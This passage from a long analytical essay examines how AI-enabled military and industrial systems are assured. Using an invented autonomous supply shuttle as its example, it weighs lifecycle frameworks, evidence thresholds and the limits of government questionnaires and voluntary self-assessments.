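Researchers have proposed several ways to organise decisions from the first idea to daily use. One is a nine-stage framework published in 2024 by a research group at the IEEE Standards Association. *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) reports that the framework identifies who should be responsible at each stage and lists five activities to repeat throughout. The framework concentrates on potential problems, conflicting guidance and legal exposure.

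Assaad, an engineer, and Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, reduce the nine stages to four: plan, design, develop and deploy. They keep three of the activities: checking legal and policy requirements, preparing the people involved, and assessing risk. This leaves 12 combinations of stage and activity instead of 45, and each needs a named person. They leave out ethics because they consider it too broad and subjective for a technical method.

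They apply the method to a command system that helps an officer find threats and direct drones. During development, the team has to test each drone, the combined system and the officer's ability to use it. For the shuttle, this would prompt the army to run trials with tired soldiers as well as dummies. The method doesn't specify how many soldiers to include or how many mistakes they may make.

*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) builds on the same IEEE framework. It proposes listing each autonomous capability of a weapon separately, with its uses, risks and the questions people should consider at each stage. In its example of a weapon that recognises people, testers should find out whether the weapon can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering. This is the right thing to test, but the entry gives no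 acceptable error rate. The US Responsible AI Toolkit and Australia's ethics checklist also rely heavily on questions.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work for the Pentagon's AI office, address evidence more directly in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Their process has three phases. In the first, the team writes down the claims it must support, the types of evidence it will use and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the result. In the second, the team tests and improves the system until the reviewers accept its assurance case. The third covers monitoring and reassessment during use, because acceptance lasts only while the risks remain acceptable and the system stays within its scope.

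The process is meant to catch problems that specialists could miss when they work separately. Security testers might check the shuttle's network for familiar weaknesses while safety engineers check its brakes. Both groups could pass the shuttle without considering a printed pattern that makes its detector ignore the wearer. A single case would need evidence from both groups to support the claim that the shuttle stops for people, which gives someone a reason to ask about the pattern.

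Like Assurance 2.0, the process has no threshold for sufficient evidence. It tells developers to set criteria but supplies none, and it also leaves roles to each organisation. The documents therefore help with different parts of the decision:

| Document | Who decides or is responsible | What the evidence should cover | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Approvers for each level of risk | Detailed requirements for data, testing and monitoring | A level that matches the risk |
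| Directive 3000.09 | Named senior officials | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | The officials' judgement |
| IEEE framework | People identified at nine stages | Legal, ethical and technical problems | No general threshold |
| Assaad and Hepworth | A named person for each activity | Law, people and risk at four stages | No threshold |
| Conn and colleagues | Decision-makers recorded for each capability | Questions about uses, risks and interactions | No threshold |
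| Kapusta and colleagues | Left to the organisation | Evidence for every claim | Criteria that the developer sets |

A general framework can't sensibly give one figure for a supply shuttle, a personnel program and a missile, so someone has to set a figure for each system before testing begins. For example, the army's contract for the shuttle could require it to confirm 999 of every 1,000 camouflaged soldiers from at least 15 metres away, day and night.

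### The case for fielding quickly

The strongest reason to hurry is that delay can also lead to deaths. In an invented example, crewed trucks make 1,000 ammunition runs a month and enemy fire kills a driver about once every 500 runs, so about two drivers die each month without the shuttle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer soldiers die per run with the shuttle than with crewed trucks, the army needs about 1,500 shuttle runs without a death, or six weeks of ordinary use. Those runs would also save about three drivers' lives. A building site without this danger could not justify gathering its evidence this way.

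Real use also reveals problems that a test range can't reproduce, such as new forms of jamming or the mud after a month of shelling. Engineers who receive daily reports can respond before the enemy changes tactics again. The British ministry warns that poor assurance can lead it to use systems too soon, while they are unsafe, or too late to benefit from them. Kapusta et al. hope that clear requirements will speed up fielding, because developers won't have to repeat tests for separate offices.

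Governments are trying to speed up procurement. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a three-month route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products that Britain opened in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average to award. Faster awards leave less time to negotiate access to the supplier's data and models, which JSP 936 recommends, even if accepting the system takes just as long.

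In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command, which a team called Project Agincourt is setting up, should begin operating by October 2027. The memo sets deadlines for tasks such as creating career paths for robotics specialists, talking with Congress and choosing a commander, but none of the milestones Vincent reports sets a standard of evidence for fielding a system. The command's approved mission includes rapid production and adaptation, so it will have good reason to use combat reports as evidence.

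### What combat experience can't show

A record of use provides much better evidence about common outcomes than about rare ones. Suppose the shuttle makes 500 runs, delivers the ammunition on 450 of them and hurts nobody. If the runs are independent, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true delivery rate is between about 87 and 92 per cent, which is precise enough for planning. With the same confidence, the army can say only that the shuttle kills someone less than once in about 170 runs. To show that the shuttle kills a civilian less than once in 100,000 runs, the army would need 300,000 runs without such a death, which would take 25 years at 1,000 runs a month.

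The record may also omit people the shuttle hit. Soldiers know whether the ammunition arrived, but nobody may go back along the road to check for casualties, and the shuttle's log may not show them. Units that depend on the shuttle have a reason to report its successes. Commanders will also tend to send it where they expect it to work, so a good record on quiet roads is weak evidence that it is safe in a crowded village. Earlier runs also become weaker evidence each time the enemy adapts or the makers retrain the detector.

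The gains and losses also fall on different people. The comparison with crewed trucks covers soldiers, whose commanders can weigh one danger to them against another. Villagers along the route don't benefit from keeping drivers out of danger, and the army still has to take feasible precautions to protect the villagers.

The army can still field the shuttle early if it guards against rare harms without relying on the shuttle's record. JSP 936 calls for limits on where, when and how a system may act. The army could keep the shuttle unarmed, restrict it to roads without civilians and cap its speed wherever soldiers walk. It could also send people or separate cameras to check the route for harm, and decide beforehand which findings would stop the runs. Five hundred successful deliveries would then justify using the shuttle to carry more ammunition, but not driving it through the village or mounting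 a gun on it.

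## What can questionnaires establish, and where do they fall short?

An organisation that buys or approves an AI system often starts by sending its developers a list of questions. In a questionnaire-based approach, the answers make up most of the assessment. The method is cheap and suits almost any system, so both ministries and armies use it. How much it can establish about a machine that could injure people depends largely on what the assessors accept as an answer.

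### Three government questionnaires

The *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3* from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) contains 146 questions that bring together the approach of the Home Office, the interior ministry. Every project answers 47 of them, high-risk or business-critical projects answer another 95, and projects that use generative AI answer four more. The shuttle would be high-risk because it could kill someone, so its team would answer 142.

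Of the questions, 87 cover planning and design, 20 cover development, 17 cover testing, 11 cover deployment, and 11 cover monitoring and maintenance. CDDO considers this balance normal for a framework that teams use mainly at the start of a project. It also sorts the questions into 15 "ethical dimensions", including legal compliance with 25 questions and model performance with 12, but safety has no dimension of its own. The counts alone don't prove much, because one demanding question about testing could be worth more than 20 about planning. The questionnaire was also written for government AI projects in general, so applying it to the shuttle tests what this kind of form can do, and it would be unfair to criticize it as a poor way to approve vehicles.

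The questionnaire's official status is weak. CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, which lists it, carries a notice that the page is an Alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page", for use only in developing later content. The questionnaire labels its high-risk questions mandatory, but that label alone doesn't make this version binding. Teams that want official advice can use the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which has guidance on GOV.UK and offers a starting point for managing risk.

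The US Department of Defense (DoD) Responsible AI Toolkit combines questions for each stage of a project with software tools that help teams answer them. DoD's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* divides the work into six steps. A team first identifies the laws, principles and risks that apply, and records each issue as a short "statement of concern". It then decides how to measure these concerns, works to reduce them, evaluates its progress, checks its records and monitors the system in use.

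Most of the early-stage questions in DoD's *RAI Toolkit* need a written answer. One is "How will error rates and failure modes be measured?" Others cover the risk that remains after mitigation and what could happen if people used the system for an unintended purpose. These would suit the shuttle much better than yes-or-no questions. Some items are "gates", which a team should settle before moving to the next stage, but the project may have to define the measure and the threshold for passing. The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority, though a team can use the resulting records to prepare for other reviews, including those for autonomous weapons.

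Political and practical support for this work has weakened. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promised "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI in place of "utopian idealism" (Defense One, 2026). In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the wider programme that supplies the toolkit's contents. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April and that the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts in February. Benchmarks and test metrics were promised for later versions of the toolkit, and the staff shortage makes them harder to deliver.

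Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, after a workshop with 104 participants. It doesn't represent government policy. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, describe its tools. Devitt also led the work on the method itself. A checklist has six items, under which the team:

- describes the military context;
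- explains which decisions the AI supports;
- explains how the AI works with its operators and how the team will prevent misuse;
- names the frameworks it will follow;
- brings in subject experts;
- uses suitable verification and validation techniques.

The team then enters each ethical risk in a table with an action, a timeline and a responsible person. For larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a set threshold, the contractor also writes a formal Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. This is a sensible use of a checklist, because the riskier projects go on to a fuller assessment. On its own, the checklist would provide little evidence about the shuttle's safety, because the last item covers all of the shuttle's testing.

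### What questionnaires do well

If each question took 15 minutes (an invented figure), one engineer could answer all 142 Home Office questions in about a working week. A safety case for the shuttle would take far longer. A construction company considering 30 AI products, most of them office software, doesn't have time to write a safety case for each. A short questionnaire can show that the shuttle needs one and the program that schedules meetings doesn't.

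Questions also work as reminders. The shuttle's engineers might not consider unintended uses until they reach the American question about them. Then someone may point out that tired workers will ride on the shuttle, or that a long load could hang in front of the lidar.

Questionnaires can also help people notice legal and ethical issues that a hazard analysis tends to miss, because the analysts are looking for ways people could get hurt. For example, the shuttle's camera films the workers all day. A form with 25 items on legal compliance has a good chance of prompting someone to ask whether the company may keep the recordings, and whether a manager may use them to discipline a worker who takes long breaks.

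*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study that shares its title with the Australian method, describes how such prompts led to further work. The project, Athena AI, is software that alerts soldiers to people and objects they are not allowed to attack, such as someone who is wounded or surrendering. A former military lawyer supplied scenarios, and workshops with lawyers and ethicists produced a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also used a sheet of questions about data, including what would happen if the system mislabelled something, then put the resulting risks in a table and reviewed them at every milestone. Roberson and colleagues consider the process a success, but several of them had worked on the method or the product. The case study shows that questions can start useful work, but it gives no error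 rates for the software, so it doesn't show whether the software became safer.

Buyers can also compare suppliers who have answered the same questions. If three companies offer shuttles and only one can't say who will monitor its vehicle after delivery, the gap is easy to see. The GAO found similar gaps when it surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles. Such answers are more credible than claims of success because the officials had little to gain by giving them.

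### A truthful yes

Suppose a questionnaire includes the question "Has the system been tested in its deployment conditions?" The shuttle team reaches this question before making the stops on wet ground that later went into the safety case. By then, to use invented figures, the shuttle has driven around the building site for 300 hours, 40 of them in the rain, and has encountered 3,000 people without hitting anyone. The team truthfully answers yes.

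But rain kept most workers indoors, so only 60 of the encounters took place on wet paths. In all 60, the detector found the person more than 25 metres away, and the shuttle slowed gently. It never braked hard from full speed on a wet path, so nobody discovered that it needs 12.5 metres to stop there. That is longer than the 10 metres at which the team requires the detector to confirm people.

A reviewer who sees only the answer can't find this gap. Several separate weaknesses in the question helped to hide it.

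The form lets the team make an assertion without providing evidence for it. If the team had attached a list of every stop, with its speed, surface and distance, a reviewer could have sorted it by surface and noticed that it contained no hard stops on wet surfaces.

The question also has no link to the shuttle's hazards, so nothing in it prompts the team to consider how rain affects the brakes. "Deployment conditions" could apply equally to a chatbot, and the team reasonably took the phrase to mean the right site and the usual weather.

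Even if the team had measured the wet stops, they could have missed the danger because the form covers each item separately. The brakes meet their specification by stopping the shuttle within 12.5 metres in the wet, and the detector meets its range requirement by confirming people at 10 metres. Only comparing the two distances shows that the shuttle could hit someone. An overall score would hide the problem further, because a team with 141 good answers out of 142 scores 99 per cent whether the bad answer concerns the brakes or the wording of a privacy notice.

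The question sets no threshold or confidence level. The team could make 20 hard stops in the wet, find that none is too long, and answer yes again. With 95 per cent confidence, that result shows only that at least 86 per cent of such stops are short enough, so as many as one in seven could be too long. To support a figure of 999 in every 1,000 with the same confidence, the team needs about 3,000 stops with none too long, as with the detector.

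Nothing on the form prompts the team to look for counter-evidence either. The question is about the tests the team ran, so the team thinks about those. Someone trying to prove the shuttle unsafe would look for conditions it had never driven in, then test its braking on the wettest path with a full load.

A questionnaire answer isn't tied to a software version. If an update makes the brakes respond more slowly, a "yes" given before the update stays on file and still appears valid.

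Finally, the team is assessing its own work. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a draft self-assessment for companies, drew criticism on this point. Cripps, a law firm, reports that most participants in a group discussing the draft thought yes-or-no questions oversimplified the issues. They also worried that companies would choose whichever answers scored well, especially if public-sector buyers made the form compulsory. The shuttle team answered honestly, but its answer would have been no more useful to the reviewer than a dishonest one.

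### Which shortfalls can a better form repair?

| Shortfall | Repairable? | How, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion in place of evidence | Yes | Require the test log with the answer |
| No threshold or confidence | Yes | Require a limit set before the test, and enough trials to support it |
| No tie to a version | Yes | Record what the team tested, and cancel the answer when it changes |
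| Self-reporting | Yes, at a cost | Pay a reviewer whom the team doesn't choose |
| No search for counter-evidence | Partly | Require failures and untested conditions; someone still has to look for them |
| No link to this system's hazards | Partly | Require the team to name a hazard from its own analysis; a general form can't supply it |
| Items judged separately | No | Someone has to write an argument that connects the answers |

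A questionnaire's inherent weaknesses come from its fixed list of questions. The list is written before anyone knows which machine it will cover, so it can't include hazards that arise from one shuttle's brakes on one site. It also has no place for the reasoning that connects one answer to another. Adding that reasoning is worthwhile, but it turns the questionnaire into the start of a safety case.

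Safety cases share some of questionnaires' other weaknesses. Their writers can also fail to think of the worker with his plasterboard, and the Nimrod safety case became paperwork when it was supposed to contain an argument. But a safety case has an obvious place for the missing comparison between 10 metres and 12.5 metres, because makers who claim that the shuttle stops before reaching people have to explain how its detector and brakes together achieve this.

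### America's voluntary self-assessments

The United States has tried self-assessment on vehicles much like the shuttle. NHTSA encourages developers of automated vehicles to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects. The subjects, which NHTSA sets out in a 2020 letter, are a good list of things to think about. They include the operational design domain, object detection, the fallback and the vehicle's behaviour after a crash.

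After an Uber test car whose operator had been watching her phone killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the NTSB examined the scheme and found that NHTSA's guidance gave little specific information on how developers should achieve the safety goals. For example, NHTSA only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring a driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate". A company could consider monitoring, decide against it and still have followed the guidance.

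Only 16 companies had submitted a report by the time of the NTSB's investigation, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The reports varied widely in subject and level of detail, and NHTSA published no evaluation of them. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* gives a later count by NTSB investigator Becic, who found reports from 23 of the 66 companies then holding California permits. He described some as detailed and technical, and others as "marketing brochures".

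The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA declined in March 2020 because it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information, and thought the voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The lack of consensus is a real difficulty, and the NTSB also accepted that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings would be hard to develop. But the NTSB instead concluded from the lack of metrics that someone has to examine all the safety areas together. Even without a standard measure of perception, a regulator can see that a test plan has no way of checking whether the driver is awake.

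NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the self-assessments as having "a very limited benefit", because they are voluntary and NHTSA doesn't evaluate them. In August 2026 the page marked several other recommendations as closed but not these two.

The Tempe investigation also found a case in which a truthful "yes" to a question about compliance with federal standards would have hidden a danger. Uber had switched off its Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own driving system was in control, to avoid possible radar interference. The car still met every applicable federal vehicle standard because none required that braking. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

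Arizona's rules show what can go wrong when a simple question decides which projects need more attention. From 1 March 2018, the state required developers to submit a written statement about safety and legal compliance if they tested without a person in the vehicle. Uber didn't have to submit one because its car had an operator inside. The crash happened 17 days after the requirement took effect. A statement might not have helped, because the state's transportation department had no process for checking the accuracy of these statements.

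The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would require manufacturers of automated vehicles to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. This would address two weaknesses of the present scheme, which is voluntary and lacks a connected argument. But if regulators don't have the staff to read the safety cases, some could become marketing material too.

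### Do checklists change what developers do?

An OECD catalogue listed 939 tools and metrics for trustworthy AI in July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK. The catalogue doesn't assess whether the tools work, and RAi UK finds little evidence that any are widely used. The paper warns that many give a false sense of security through "checkbox compliance" and offer no meaningful measure of success beyond self-assessment.

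One of the programme's projects tested a set of cards at the software company Kainos. The cards cover 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and suggested actions. Delivery managers used them in their own projects and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. They liked the cards and found that handling them helped people engage more than reading points on a board. They also said that the cards took extra time and that they weren't sure how clients would react. The survey recorded managers' opinions of the cards, which are useful for improving them but can't establish whether the resulting software was any better.

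Michael Madaio and colleagues studied AI fairness checklists in 2020 by designing one with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and support people who already wanted to raise concerns. They also thought its effect would depend on the organisation's culture. For example, an engineer who suspects that nobody has tested the brakes in the rain could point to a checklist item and insist on an answer, but this would help only if managers listened.

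The best evidence on outcomes comes from surgery. A 2009 study in eight hospitals worldwide found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of operations after surgical teams adopted a World Health Organization checklist. A much larger 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found that deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent after the hospitals introduced surgical checklists, a difference small enough to be chance. The hospitals had reported almost universal use, but that doesn't show how carefully each team went through the items. Answers on a surgical checklist are also easier to check than those on most AI questionnaires. Several people in the room can immediately confirm that they have the right patient, whereas a one-word answer to the question about deployment conditions summarises months of testing.

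None of these studies compares outcomes between questionnaires and safety cases, so they can't show that replacing one with the other would prevent injuries. A comparison based on injuries would need an enormous number of machines, but a smaller experiment could test how well each document helps reviewers find faults, which is its main purpose. Researchers could hide known faults, such as the missing wet stops, in the records of an invented project, then give some reviewers a completed questionnaire and others a safety case. They could count how many faults each group found and measure how long it took.

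### Prompts inside a safety case

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles' safety cases, makes more demanding use of a checklist. Its many prompts range from mandatory to recommended and include pitfalls, which are mistakes a team could easily make. The team must respond to the prompts in its safety case, and may have to justify setting one aside even where the standard allows it. An independent assessor then examines the safety case.

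For the shuttle, a prompt about slippery surfaces would lead the team to write a subclaim about stopping in the wet. The team would then need evidence for the subclaim and would have to connect it to the main claim that the shuttle stops before reaching people. To do so, they would have to compare the wet stopping distance with the distance at which the detector confirms a person. The list and the safety case cover each other's weaknesses, since the team might overlook wet surfaces without the list and might not make this comparison without the safety case.

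A list of prompts can cover only the dangers its writers thought of, though new editions can add lessons from accidents. A hurried team can write two vague sentences under every prompt and produce a very long safety case with little information about the shuttle. The NTSB also noted in 2019 that UL 4600, then still a draft, was not expected to contain comprehensive guidance on testing vehicles under development, as Uber was doing in Tempe.

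### The shuttle question, rewritten

A buyer can also put the missing parts into the questions themselves. The old question could become: "For each hazard that depends on stopping, what is the longest distance this version needs to stop within its operational design domain, and how do you know?" Nobody can answer that with a yes. With invented test results, the shuttle team's answer might look like this:

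| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle moves towards a person without braking in time |
| Claim | From full speed on level, wet paths, it stops within 12.5 metres of confirming a person at least 999 times in 1,000 |
| Connected claim | The detector confirms people by 15 metres, which leaves 2.5 metres to spare |
| Threshold | No stop longer than 12.5 metres in 3,000, for 95 per cent confidence; set before testing |
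| Evidence | A log of 3,000 stops with a full load, each triggered by the detector confirming a dummy; the longest was 12.3 metres |
| Counter-evidence | Four stops over 12 metres, all with worn tyres; no tests on mud or ice |
| Version | Braking software 4.2, detector 17, the current brakes and tyre type; the answer lapses if any of these changes |
| Independent reviewer | An assessor hired by the site's director chose 100 of the stops, watched them and checked the log |

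The team that had driven for 40 hours in the rain would have had to leave this form's evidence field empty, because it had not tested hard stops in the wet. A reviewer can notice an empty field much more easily than a misleading yes. The counter-evidence field is useful even when the shuttle passes, because the director could respond to it by setting a limit on tyre wear and keeping the shuttle off muddy paths until someone has tested it there.

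The form doesn't help with a hazard the team overlooks, because nobody would fill one in for it. The connected claim also covers only one link in the argument, so a hidden dependency such as a shared computer could still go unnoticed.

The longer form also loses much of the questionnaire's appeal. If each answer took two days (again an invented figure), 142 answers would take one person more than a year. It makes more sense to keep the short questions for most subjects and use the long form only where a wrong answer could lead to an injury. For the shuttle, that might mean 15 questions and six weeks of work, plus time for the tests. The team should choose those 15 from its hazard analysis. If it chose only questions with unsatisfactory answers on the short form, it would miss the one about deployment conditions, because that answer was yes.
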